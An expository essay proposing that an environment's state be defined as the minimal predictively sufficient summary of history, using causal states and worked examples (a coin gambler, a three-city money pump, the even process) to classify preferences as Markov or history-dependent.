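# Predictive sufficiency as a definition of the environment's state

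## State, history and the proposal to let prediction define the state

In the theory of sequential decisions, the state of an environment describes how things are now and leaves out how they got that way. Economists, control engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error) all rely on the idea, and most of their standard methods assume that an agent's goals concern states. Some goals, such as keeping a promise or doing a job in the right order, do not seem to fit because they concern the past as well as the present. Whether they really fall outside the theory depends on what the state includes, and theorists mostly leave that to whoever builds the model.

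One proposal removes the choice of state by defining it as the least information about the past needed to predict every future observation under every course of action. Statisticians call a summary of data *sufficient* when it works as well as the data themselves, so a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does is *predictively sufficient*.

### Actions, observations and histories

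An agent and an environment interact through an *interface*, which consists of a fixed set of actions the agent can take and a fixed set of observations it can receive. For a person at a vending machine, the actions are the buttons she can press, and the observations are whatever drops into the tray, including nothing. At each time step, the agent takes one action and receives one observation. The *history* is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, such as "button 4, water; button 7, nothing; button 7, crisps".

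*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an environment as a function $e$ that takes a history $h$ and a next action $a$ and returns a probability $e(o \mid h, a)$ for each observation $o$. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for actions, which makes it the same thing as a *policy*, the field's word for a rule that picks actions. Neither definition requires the environment to have hidden workings or a state.

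Many textbooks start with the state already given. In the loop that opens *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives a state from the environment, acts, and then receives a reward and a new state. The book adds that in real systems the agent often does not observe the full state and may need memory. Starting from histories avoids assuming that somebody already knows what the state is.

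### States and the Markov property

If we start from histories, a state is a summary of a history. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) writes this summary as a function $\Phi$, so that $\Phi(h)$ is the state after history $h$. Defining the state then means choosing $\Phi$, which can keep the whole history ($\Phi(h) = h$), discard all of it (the same value for every history), or keep part of it.

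A summary of the history has the *Markov property* when, given the summary and the next action, the rest of the history makes no difference to the probabilities of what comes next. Chess is the usual example. Against an opponent whose way of playing does not change, the current board is nearly a Markov state, and *Feature Markov Decision Processes* describes it as enough to play well, with no role for the earlier moves. But earlier moves can matter. A player may castle only if the king and the rook have never moved, so two boards that look identical can allow different moves. A Markov state for chess must therefore also include the facts about the past that affect what can happen next, such as who may still castle and which positions have already occurred (a third repetition lets a player claim a draw).

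The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the process. Any process can have a Markov state if the state includes enough information about the past.

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states with this property, a set of actions, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The chapter's example is a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. Searching on a high battery leaves the level high with probability $\alpha$ and low with probability $1-\alpha$. Searching on a low battery leaves it low with probability $\beta$; otherwise the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot at a reward of −3, and the battery goes back to high. Each can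 earns +1. A robot with a low battery has the same prospects after one search as after ten, so $p$ does not depend on earlier searches.

The chapter sets few limits on what may serve as a state. Sensor readings qualify, as do memories of past sensations and even the condition of having just been surprised. The chapter describes choosing a state as "at present more art than science". This freedom is harmless for an engineer who wants a working robot, but it becomes a problem when somebody wants to say what kind of preferences an agent has.

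### Utility over states and utility over histories

A *utility* function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the plan with the higher expected utility. If the outcomes are states, the number depends only on the state, not on how it came about. For example, someone who wants a warm house this evening does not mind whether the boiler or the sun warmed it.

If the outcomes are whole histories, the number can depend on how the world reached its final state. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) describes a person who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not be content to play only the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. It also describes an author who wants at least one person to read his book in every one of the next thousand years. In the final year, the world may hold no trace of whether anybody read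 it four centuries earlier, so no snapshot of the world would show whether he got his wish.

The contrast looks firm, but a few lines of notation remove it. Let $U$ be any utility on histories, and let the state be the whole history:

$$s_t = h_t, \qquad \Pr(s_{t+1} = hao \mid s_t = h,\, a) = e(o \mid h, a), \qquad u(s_t) = U(h_t).$$

Here $hao$ is the history $h$ followed by one more action and observation. The new state is the whole history, so it is Markov and $u$ is a function of it. *State augmentation* means adding facts about the past to the state until a history-dependent preference becomes a function of the state. For the song, it is enough for the state to include the last note played and whether all the earlier notes came in order, which is much less than the whole history.

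*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) uses this construction, defining its transition probabilities and value functions on histories. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which makes no special assumption about the environment, states that in general no sufficient statistic is simpler than the history itself.

So the claim that an agent's preferences are Markov rules out nothing until someone fixes the state. Requiring the state to be a full physical description of the present, with no histories, does not help much. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* points out that people who return to where they started are slightly older and have new memories, and that the sun has moved. If the description is fine enough, no state ever recurs, and a utility function over such states can depend on the past through the traces it left. If the description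 is coarser, somebody has to decide which details to drop. Debates over whether coherent agents, including AI systems, must maximise a utility function sharpened this question, because the answer has little content until the outcomes are fixed.

### Letting prediction define the state

*Predictive Representations of State*, by Littman, Sutton and Singh, describes two dominant ways of supplying a state. One is to hypothesise a hidden structure that generates the observations, then estimate its current condition. The other is to use a simple function of past observations, such as the last few. Both leave much for the modeller to decide. With two actions and two observations, a window on the last three steps gives $4^3 = 64$ states, however many the system needs.

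Their alternative starts from *tests*. A test is a finite sequence of future actions paired with the observations that might follow. "Press 7 and get crisps, then press 7 and get nothing" is a test of length two. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, treat a test as an experiment on the system that succeeds if exactly those observations appear when the agent takes those actions. The *prediction* of the test after history $h$ is its probability of success, which the environment function gives one step at a time:

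$$p(a_1o_1 \cdots a_ko_k \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} e(o_i \mid h\,a_1o_1 \cdots a_{i-1}o_{i-1},\; a_i).$$

The proposal is then a single line. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when every test has the same probability after both:

$$h \sim h' \iff p(t \mid h) = p(t \mid h') \ \text{ for every test } t.$$

Histories related in this way are *predictively equivalent*, and each class of them is a *minimal predictive state*. Singh and colleagues describe an infinite table with a row for each history, a column for each test, and a prediction in each cell. Two histories share a state when their rows are identical. They treat the table as the system itself, not a model of it, so defining states from the table adds no assumption beyond the interface. These states contain the *least* information sufficient for prediction. The whole history would give equally good predictions but would separate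 histories with identical rows, while merging two different rows would make at least one prediction wrong.

The formula contains only histories, tests and the environment function. It has no term for reward or utility, so two people get the same states from the same machine even if one likes crisps and the other hates them. It has no term for the agent's policy either, because each test supplies its own actions. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) use the same relation in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* and stress that equivalent histories must give the same predictions under all possible future actions, including those the agent would never take.

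The predictive definition keeps the state independent of the agent's preferences only if reward is left out of the observations. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives an observation and a reward together as one percept. If reward is one of the things to predict, changing the reward function can split a class of histories or merge two of them, and the state again depends on what the agent wants.

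*Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) counts at least six independent inventions of the idea. They include the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account of explanation, which goes back to the 1960s, a 1975 construction by the probabilist Frank Knight, and the work of the physicists Crutchfield and Young in 1989. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) wrote that the aim was to "let the process describe itself, on its own terms". These independent inventions are some evidence that the construction does not reflect one school's taste. But that evidence is about prediction, because the inventors aimed to predict and explain processes, and using the result to sort preferences is new.

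A theorem of Blackwell and Girshick, which *Prediction Processes* cites as the reason to care about sufficiency, does not close that gap. Under the theorem, the best strategy for any loss function needs only a sufficient statistic, never the full data. But the loss in such a theorem depends on the agent's choice and on what it is trying to predict, which here is the future. The singer's loss depends on notes she has already played, so the guarantee does not extend to her or to other agents with history-dependent preferences.

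### A check for preferences, run on a fair coin

A *plan* is a policy for the steps to come: it picks the next action from whatever has happened since now. To evaluate a plan $\pi$ after history $h$, list the possible futures $f$ of some fixed length and weight the utility of each complete history by the probability of that future:

$$V_h(\pi) = \sum_f p(f \mid h)\,\pi(f)\,U(hf),$$

where $\pi(f)$ is 1 if the actions in $f$ are those the plan would take and 0 if they are not. A preference is *Markov* if, for any two predictively equivalent histories $h$ and $h'$, the numbers $V_h$ and $V_{h'}$ put all plans in the same order. It is *history-dependent* if some pair of equivalent histories gives two different orders.

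The definition works because a future is a test, so if $h \sim h'$, then $p(f \mid h) = p(f \mid h')$ for every future $f$. Any change in the ranking must therefore come from $U$, which represents what the agent wants, and not from what it has reason to expect.

The check compares only how plans rank, so a history that adds ten points to every plan's value does not affect the result. A *Markov reward* is a number that depends on the current state, action and next observation, and is summed over time with a discount. When the states are the predictive ones, such a reward always passes, because past rewards add the same amount to every plan and the discount already accrued scales every plan's future rewards equally. There are separate theorems on whether every preference that passes comes from such a reward.

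In another example, a gambler bets or passes at each step, then sees a fair coin land heads or tails. Each toss is independent of the bets and of earlier tosses, so a test of length $k$ has probability $(1/2)^k$ after every history. All rows of the table are therefore identical, and every history leads to the coin's single minimal predictive state.

Nora wants money. A bet wins her 2 on heads and costs her 1 on tails, so each bet is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 - \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ on average, whatever has come up before. After every history, she ranks plans by their expected number of bets, so her preference is Markov.

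Tom likes the feeling of betting straight after tails and dislikes betting straight after heads. If each bet straight after tails earns him +1 and each bet straight after heads earns him −1, then looking one step ahead, betting is worth 1 after a history that ends in tails and −1 after one that ends in heads. Passing is worth 0 after either. The two histories are predictively equivalent, but his ranking of betting and passing reverses between them, so his preference is history-dependent.

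Tom knows that the odds are even, but his preferences still depend on the last toss. By contrast, a gambler who bets after tails because he thinks heads is due has a false belief, and his utility may be exactly Nora's. State augmentation would add the last toss to the state, so that Tom's utility depended only on the state and his bet. The predictive definition rules this out, because "last toss heads" and "last toss tails" give every test the same probability and are therefore one state, even though Tom cares about the difference.

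### Four requirements

The predictive state separates Nora from Tom, as one would hope. That alone does not show that it is the right definition of the state, because many other definitions would separate them too. To count as privileged, the predictive state has to meet four requirements.

1. The state must be unique. If two different groupings of histories could each claim to be the least sufficient one, somebody would have to choose between them, and the proposal would have gained nothing. *Prediction Processes* gives a proof that only one grouping qualifies, apart from histories that have probability zero.

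2. The state must not depend on the preference under judgement. Tom shows why: if his own tastes could help to fix the state, the last toss would go in and he would pass, and so would everybody else. The formula meets this requirement as written, provided that reward stays out of the observations.

3. The state must not depend on the observer, meaning the sensors an agent happens to have or the actions it happens to favour. The formula takes the interface as given, and interfaces are partly a matter of convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows the boundary between agent and environment to sit in different places for different purposes, and counts a robot's own motors as part of its environment. If Tom's preference were Markov for a gambler with a high-speed camera and history-dependent for a gambler without one, the label would tell us about cameras.

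4. Small changes must not overturn the verdicts. The relation $\sim$ demands exact equality for infinitely many tests, and no one can measure a probability exactly. If a bias too slight for any gambler to notice could move Tom from one side of the line to the other, the classification would depend on how the mint made the coin, and Tom's wishes would have little to do with it.

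## A traveller who pays to go round in a circle

A traveller goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying 50 dollars for each leg. She ends where she began, 150 dollars poorer. Whether she has wasted her money depends on what she was choosing between, so a state that met the four requirements would be useful here.

The case comes from arguments about *coherence*, which roughly means having preferences that do not work against each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* quotes a version by Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, meaning some other strategy does strictly better, in this case staying at home. There are six consistent ways to rank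 three cities, and any of them would stop the traveller paying to go in circles, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one city over another.

### Two readings of the trip

Richard Ngo gives two readings of the case in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. In one, the outcomes are states. Suppose the traveller makes each ride for the sake of the city at the end of it, and could have stayed put each time. Writing $F$, $J$ and $B$ for the three cities and measuring their value to her in dollars, the rides are worth their price only if

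$$u(J) \ge u(F) + 50, \qquad u(B) \ge u(J) + 50, \qquad u(F) \ge u(B) + 50.$$

Adding the three lines gives $0 \ge 150$, so no values for the cities make all three rides worthwhile.

On the other reading, the outcomes are whole histories of the world, or *trajectories*. Only one trajectory ever happens, and the traveller may rank trajectories that contain a loop above those that do not. Ngo concludes that on this reading no set of observed choices is incoherent.

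He takes this point from Rohin Shah, who argued that some utility function over histories fits any behaviour whatsoever. Let $\pi$ be any policy that picks one action after each history, and award a point for every step at which the agent does what $\pi$ would do:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ earns the point every time, and nothing can do better. This holds even for a robot that only twitches. (If the process can end early, the points must also stop for good after the first departure from $\pi$. Otherwise the agent might depart once in order to survive and collect more.)

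AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that finding a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour does not make the behaviour coherent, because coherence also depends on what the creature actually prefers. A utility function that rewards round trips therefore does not excuse a traveller who wants only money, though it does excuse one who loves round trips. The essay imagines an airline boasting that it has "money pumped" a passenger who paid to fly away on holiday and back home, which does not worry the passenger.

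Neither reading satisfied Ngo. If an agent cares only about states, it cannot have goals such as playing a whole song, and if it cares about trajectories, no behaviour is ruled out. He also points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of trajectories. Sorting outcomes by the features humans find important could save the claim, but the formal arguments would then no longer apply. He later added a note saying he had lost confidence in his two definitions but not in the essay's overall argument.

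### The trip with predictive states

The predictive definition sorts outcomes in a way that doesn't depend on what humans find important. To apply it, we need an interface. At each step the traveller can stay where she is or ask for a ticket to either of the other two cities, and she then observes which city she is in. She starts in San Francisco with 200 dollars and earns nothing. A ticket costs 50 dollars, and if she cannot pay, the clerk refuses and she stays where she is.

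The state depends on the traveller's money, even though money is neither an action nor an observation. Three steps at home and one trip round the circle both end in San Francisco, but the first history leaves her 200 dollars and the second leaves her 50. The test "ask for San Jose and arrive, then ask for Berkeley and arrive" therefore has probability 1 after the first and 0 after the second, so the two histories are not predictively equivalent. If two histories end in the same city with the same money, every test has the same probability after both, because nothing else affects where she can go. The minimal predictive state is thus her city together with the number of tickets she can still afford.

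Three steps with three choices each give 27 histories, which lead to only nine states. One state is San Francisco with 50 dollars, which the traveller reaches whether she goes round by San Jose first or by Berkeley first. The state does not include the route because no test depends on it.

Suppose Ruth cares only about which city she ends in and how much money she has left, and prefers more money to less. After the trip she is in San Francisco with 50 dollars. If she had stayed there, she would have 200, so she has wasted 150 dollars.

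Clara's utility is the money she has left, plus 200 if she has visited both of the other cities and come home. The trip is worth $50 + 200 = 250$ to her and staying is worth 200, so she prefers to go. To check whether her preference is Markov, we can compare two histories that both end in San Jose with 50 dollars and one step to go. In one she went to San Jose, then Berkeley, then back to San Jose, and in the other she went to San Jose, then home, then back to San Jose.

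| Route so far | Ticket to San Francisco | Stay in San Jose |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose, Berkeley, San Jose | 200 | 50 |
| San Jose, San Francisco, San Jose | 0 | 50 |

The state is the same in both rows but her ranking of the two actions reverses, so Clara's preference is history-dependent. A list of cities visited would hide this, but like Tom's last toss it changes no test and stays out of the state. Nor can Ruth plead that she came home slightly older, unless that changes the probability of some test. (If one does, even slightly, the definition as it stands counts it.)

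A traveller who enjoys trains fits neither description. She enjoys the action of riding, so her reward is Markov and she has not wasted her money. The trip is therefore evidence of waste or a history-dependent preference only if she values the rides purely as a means. *consistencies as meta preferences* offers another innocent explanation. A person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep going round. If the interface includes a calendar, the day of the week is part of the state and this person's preference is Markov. The ticket system described here has no calendar, so the day makes no difference to any test and the same preference is history-dependent.

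People also travel to find things out. Ngo thought an agent's memories therefore had to count as part of the state, since going from a good place to a bad one and back just to learn something would otherwise look incoherent. But the predictive state already contains what the traveller learned, provided it bears on what she may observe later. Suppose a fair coin, tossed before she set out, decided whether a museum in Berkeley would be open all year. Before the trip, the test "go to Berkeley and find it open" has probability ½. After it, the probability is 1 or 0, as long as she can afford to go again. So she has come home in a different state, and the difference may be worth the fare.

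Shah's construction still works in a weaker form. If $\pi$ takes the same action after any two equivalent histories, the points it earns depend only on the state and the action, so they are a Markov reward. Any behaviour that ignores the part of the past that doesn't affect predictions therefore fits some Markov reward. We can use the predictive state to show that Clara's preference depends on history, but to conclude that Ruth was wasting money we also had to know that she wanted it.

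### Where different paths meet

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth proves that some behaviour conflicts with every goal of a certain kind. In his setting, the current state and action determine the next state, and the agent's action may depend on the state and the time. The agent is rewarded only for the state at a final time $T$. If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal and the goal is trivial.

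The proof begins at the end and works backwards. The value of being in state $s$ at an earlier time is the value of the best state the agent can move to next:

$$V(s, t) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V(s', t+1).$$

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value. Suppose the agent can move to either $a$ or $b$ from state $x$ and from state $y$, and the policy picks $a$ from $x$ but $b$ from $y$. If the policy is optimal, the choice at $x$ implies that the value of $a$ is at least that of $b$, and the choice at $y$ implies the reverse, so $a$ and $b$ have equal value. The value of each is the value of the final state the policy reaches from it, so those two final states must also have equal value.

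If the policy's choices link $p$ with $q$ and $q$ with $r$, all three final states have the same value. If every final state is linked in this way, the policy is optimal only for the trivial goal. Otherwise, Wentworth ranks the linked groups by which ones the policy picks over others, and giving higher values to higher-ranked groups produces a non-trivial goal for which the policy is optimal.

His example, put in terms of the three cities, is a traveller with a free rail pass who always stays where she is. She won't leave San Francisco for San Jose or San Jose for San Francisco, and the same holds for every other pair of cities, so she cannot care where she ends up.

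With paid tickets, the same reasoning applies to final states several steps away. Suppose the traveller has 150 dollars and two steps left. From San Jose, her policy is to ride straight home and stay there, which leaves her 100 dollars. From Berkeley, it is to go home by way of San Jose, which leaves her 50. She could have ended at home with either amount from either city, so her policy is optimal only if she does not care about the 50-dollar difference. The original circular trip implies only that she values being in San Francisco with 50 dollars at least as much as being there with 200. This is true of someone who prefers to have less money, so the trip alone does not make anyone incoherent.

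The argument depends on different paths leading to the same state. If every history is its own state, each state has only one predecessor, so no two states at the same time can lead to the same final state, and none of the equalities arises. We can then give each final history a value of minus one for every step at which it departs from $\pi$, which makes $\pi$ the best policy from every point on. This is Shah's utility function with a constant subtracted. With predictive states, the theorem can still apply to the ticket system, where 27 histories lead to nine states, and which paths meet doesn't depend on what the traveller wants.

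Wentworth says the restriction to final states is essential, since rewards along the way could make any policy optimal for some non-trivial goal. He expects randomness in the transitions to be easy to add, but says that uncertainty about the current state breaks the proof. Predictive states help here because each one is a function of what the agent has done and seen, so an agent that remembers its history always knows which one it is in. They may help less in some processes with hidden parts, where almost every history gives slightly different predictions and so few paths lead to the same state.

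### An agent that cares what a ledger says

A commenter on the theorem pointed out that it is trivial whenever the agent starts in one place and no two routes lead to the same end, and asked whether the real world is like that. The laws of physics are reversible, so in principle the present contains a complete record of the past. One could therefore restate a wish never to use one's little finger as a wish about the state of the world on 1 January 2050, using an extremely long condition on the speeds of air molecules. The commenter thought this an irrelevant technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, different routes do lead to the same place.

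The commenter gave the example of an agent that cares what entries a ledger of past events contains on that date. The agent could do whatever it liked for 25 years, then hack into the ledger and change the entries. If nobody could break into the ledger, the commenter thought, the agent's preference would not really be about the distant future, and the ledger would be a way of building an agent with preferences over trajectories. Someone replied that the original point was technically correct, and stressed that the theorem assumes the agent observes the entire state, which no real agent does at the level of molecules.

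With predictive states, the molecules matter only if they change the probability of some test on the agent's interface. The ledger matters if somebody can read it. If the agent can forge entries without leaving any other trace, an honest history and a forged one lead to the same state. A preference about the ledger's entries is therefore Markov, but a preference about what really happened is history-dependent.

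Now suppose that nobody can alter the ledger and that it records everything. If two histories differ in any recorded deed, the test of opening the ledger at that page distinguishes them, so they never lead to the same state. The predictive definition then conflicts with the commenter's view, because it makes a preference about the recorded past Markov. A wish never to have lied can therefore change from history-dependent to Markov when somebody locks the ledger, even though the person has not changed. The label describes a preference within an environment, not the agent alone. Wentworth's theorem also becomes empty in this environment, because no two paths lead to the same state.

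### Grouping outcomes by what agents might care about

A comment on Ngo's essay proposed a different way to stop Shah's construction, by grouping together whole trajectories that no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish. An *optimisation process* is anything that steers towards some results over others, such as a person, a company or natural selection. If an agent twitches according to a random sequence, nobody is likely to care about that exact sequence, so trajectories with other twitches fall into the same group. No utility function on the groups can then favour the trajectory that happened, so the construction fails and coherence again rules out some behaviour.

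This grouping has one clear advantage over the predictive state: it treats the singer's goal as an ordinary goal about outcomes, since people care whether they really performed the whole song. The predictive definition makes that goal history-dependent whenever the earlier notes leave no trace.

This grouping requires us to know what everyone wants before we can say what the outcomes are. A reply to the proposal made the related complaint that once the argument relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, coherence contributes little to it. Someone also has to decide how improbable an interest must be before it no longer counts as "likely". The grouping also fails the requirement that the state must not depend on the preference being judged. Clara distinguishes trajectories that contain a round trip from those that don't, so if her interest counts, they become separate outcomes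 even for Ruth, who has no interest in round trips. If Clara gives up collecting and nobody else takes it up, the outcomes merge, although no fare or timetable has changed. The predictive state is the same in both cases, because the clerk sells the same tickets whatever either of them wants.

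## A signal whose 1s come in pairs: causal states

In the ticket system, anyone who knew the rules could work out that the state was a city and a number of affordable tickets. In many environments, an observer isn't given the rules and has only the record of what has happened so far. *Computational mechanics*, a theory of structure in random processes that grew out of physics, studies this situation and calls a minimal predictive state a *causal state*. In its basic examples, a source emits one symbol after another with no agent to influence it, and a test is a string of symbols that might come next.

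### The even process

One standard example, the *even process*, is a source with two hidden conditions, A and B. In A, it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability ½. In B, it always emits 1 and goes back to A. The output might begin 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0. The source emits 0 only in A, so the 1s between two 0s always come in pairs.

Suppose an observer starts her record just after a 0, when the source must be in A. She sees the symbols but not the hidden condition. These are the correct predictions after a few short histories:

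| Record so far | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the next two are 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | ½ | 0 |
| 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 1 0 | ½ | 0 |

Only two patterns occur, however long the history. The source is in A if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and in B if it is odd. Histories with the same parity leave the source in the same condition, so every test has the same probability after each of them, while histories with different parity give different probabilities for the next symbol. The even process therefore has two causal states, "even run" and "odd run", where a run of no 1s counts as even.

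The observer cannot replace the run with a fixed number of recent symbols. Suppose she keeps only the last $k$ symbols. She will have kept only 1s whether the last 0 was followed by $k$ 1s or by $k+1$. But one of these runs is even and the other odd, and the next symbol is 0 with probability ½ after the even run and never after the odd one. This works for every $k$, which is why Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, describe the process as infinite-order Markov. With $k = 10$, 232 different windows can occur, and the observer still cannot tell which probability applies when her window contains no 0, which happens about 3% of the time. Yet one bit is enough to predict as well as possible if she flips it at every 1 and resets it at every 0.

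### Two numbers for one process

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the long-run shares of time that the source spends in A and B. It reaches B only from A, and when it is in A it moves to B half the time, so $\pi_B = \tfrac12\pi_A$. The shares add up to 1, so $\pi_A = \tfrac23$ and $\pi_B = \tfrac13$.

The *statistical complexity* of a process is the average number of bits it takes to specify its current causal state:

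$$C = -\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

Recording a source's current state would take one bit if its two states were equally common. Here even runs are more common than odd ones, so one could record the current states of a thousand separate sources in about 918 bits.

The *entropy rate* is the uncertainty about the next symbol for an observer who knows the causal state. After an even run the next symbol has one bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin flip, and after an odd run it has none. The average is $\tfrac23 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0 = \tfrac23$ bit per symbol. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) also gives 0.918 for this quantity, but the paper's own formula gives ⅔. An observer who has lost track of the run has an uncertainty of 0.918 bits, because the next symbol is then 0 with probability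 $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$. Keeping track of the run therefore reduces the uncertainty by about a quarter of a bit per symbol.

Either the entropy rate or the statistical complexity can be zero while the other is positive. A fair coin has an entropy rate of one bit per flip and a statistical complexity of zero, while a source that alternates 0 1 0 1 has an entropy rate of zero and a complexity of one bit. Neither number measures how far back an observer has to look to identify the current state. The *golden mean process* never emits two 0s in a row, but after a 1 it is a fair coin. It has the same complexity and entropy rate as the even process, and spends the same shares of time in its two states, but an observer can identify its state from the last symbol alone.

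The shares also explain why the record had to start after a 0. If an observer starts watching at a random moment, the probability that the source is in A is ⅔ at first, ½ after a single 1, ⅔ again after two, and so on until she sees a 0. She should expect a 0 next with probability ⅓ when the probability of A is ⅔, and ¼ when it is ½, so these two conditions of partial ignorance are two more causal states. She never returns to them after the first 0, so Shalizi and Crutchfield call them transient.

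### The general construction

For any process, the causal states are the classes of predictively equivalent histories. One can build them in stages, first grouping all histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting the groups whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. For a source that repeats 0 0 1, the first stage gives two groups, because the next symbol is 0 both just after the 1 and just after the first 0. The second stage separates those two cases, giving three causal states. For the even process, the first stage already gives the causal states.

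Causal states have the Markov property. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same state and add the same symbol $s$ to each. For any string $t$ that might follow,

$$p(t \mid hs) = \frac{p(st \mid h)}{p(s \mid h)},$$

and the right-hand side is the same for $h'$, so the two longer histories are again in the same state. The current state and the next symbol therefore fix the next state, whatever came earlier.

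The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the *ε-machine* of the process. For the even process it consists of two tables, one for each symbol, whose rows are the current state and whose columns are the next one, with "even run" first:

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

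After an even run of 1s, the string 0 1 1 0 has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$, and the string 0 1 0 has probability zero.

In this example the ε-machine is a copy of the source, but an ε-machine can be much simpler than the mechanism that produces the signal. Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, describe a source with three hidden conditions arranged in a ring. At each step, with equal probability, it either emits 0 and stays put or emits 1 and moves to the next condition. Its output is a series of fair coin flips, so it has only one causal state, however many conditions the ring has.

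Crutchfield and Shalizi use the example against *thermodynamic depth*, a measure of complexity that depends on the choice of states for the system. Treating one state as $n$ equally likely states adds an amount proportional to $\log n$ to the depth, and lumping all the states into one reduces it to zero. Utility theory has the same problem with state augmentation. Crutchfield and Shalizi's remedy is to use causal states.

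### Why no other grouping does as well with less

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove three things about which groupings of histories are sufficient for predicting strings of every length:

1. The causal states are sufficient.
2. Every other sufficient grouping refines them, meaning that each of its groups lies inside a single causal state.
3. Any sufficient grouping with the same statistical complexity is the same grouping, except on histories of probability zero.

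The first follows from the definition, because all histories in a causal state share the same predictions. For the second, suppose some group mixes histories from two causal states, a fraction $\lambda$ from one with prediction $P$ and the rest from the other with prediction $Q$. The best prediction for the group as a whole is the average of the two, and an average is more uncertain than its parts are on average:

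$$H(\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q) > \lambda H(P) + (1-\lambda)H(Q) \quad \text{whenever } P \ne Q \text{ and } 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. The observer who lost track of the run is an example: she mixes even and odd runs, and her uncertainty is 0.918 bits per symbol where ⅔ would do. A sufficient grouping cannot afford such a loss, so it never mixes causal states.

This also gives the third result, that the rival grouping is at least as complex as the causal states. If each group lies inside one causal state, the group determines the state, so the state can carry no more information than the group. The two groupings are equally complex only if the state also determines the group, in which case they are the same. Suppose an observer of the even process distinguishes "the last symbol was 0" from "an even run of two or more 1s". She then has three groups, each with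 probability ⅓, and uses $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits to make the same predictions she could make with 0.918 bits using the causal states.

The result depends on predicting strings of *every* length. An observer who wanted to predict only the next symbol of the source that repeats 0 0 1 would need two groups instead of three.

The exception for histories of probability zero matters little. In the even process, a record containing 0 1 0 can never occur, so it makes no difference where a rival grouping puts it. Shalizi and Crutchfield use infinitely long histories, where the problem case is an endless run of 1s, whose length is neither even nor odd. No agent will have to choose after such a history, so we can ignore it when judging preferences.

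The theorem also assumes that we know the exact probability of every string, that these probabilities do not change over time, and that the alphabet is fixed. Shalizi and Crutchfield think most of the results extend formally to processes whose probabilities do change, but they are unsure how much the extensions mean. The alphabet matters because a different instrument may register different symbols and so give different states for the same source.

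They also assume that predictions use only the signal's own past, which they count as an advantage. A second copy of a document lets us predict the first perfectly whether the document is gibberish or a well-argued paper, so we learn nothing about the pattern in either. Finally, they assume that nobody acts on the source, though Barnett and Crutchfield extend the construction to processes with inputs.

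### The same wish with two different signals

Ines watches the signal. At each step she can wait or press a button that switches the signal off for good. She wants to switch it off on an even run of 1s, and a run of no 1s counts as even. Her utility is 1 if she succeeds, and 0 if she presses on an odd run or never presses. (The button adds one more state, "off", in which she has nothing left to decide.)

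Suppose first that the source is the even process. After an even run, pressing now is worth 1, and waiting one step before pressing is worth ½, because the next symbol may be a 1 and make the run odd. After an odd run, pressing now is worth 0 and waiting one step is worth 1, because the next symbol must be a 1, which makes the run even. Ines's ranking of the two plans reverses, but this is compatible with a Markov preference because the two histories are in different causal states. Her preference is in fact Markov, because whether the run will be even when she presses depends only on whether it is even now and on the symbols still to come, so two histories in the same state give every plan the same value.

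Now suppose that somebody replaces the source with a fair coin that shows 0 or 1. After an even run, the two plans are again worth 1 and ½. After an odd run, pressing now is worth 0. Waiting one step is worth 1, because a 1 makes the run even and a 0 starts a new run with no 1s in it, which also counts as even. All four numbers are the same as before:

| Run of 1s so far | Press now | Wait one step, then press | Causal state, even process | Causal state, fair coin |
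|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 1 | ½ | even run | the only state |
| odd | 0 | 1 | odd run | the only state |

With the coin, though, both rows belong to one causal state, so Ines's preference is history-dependent.

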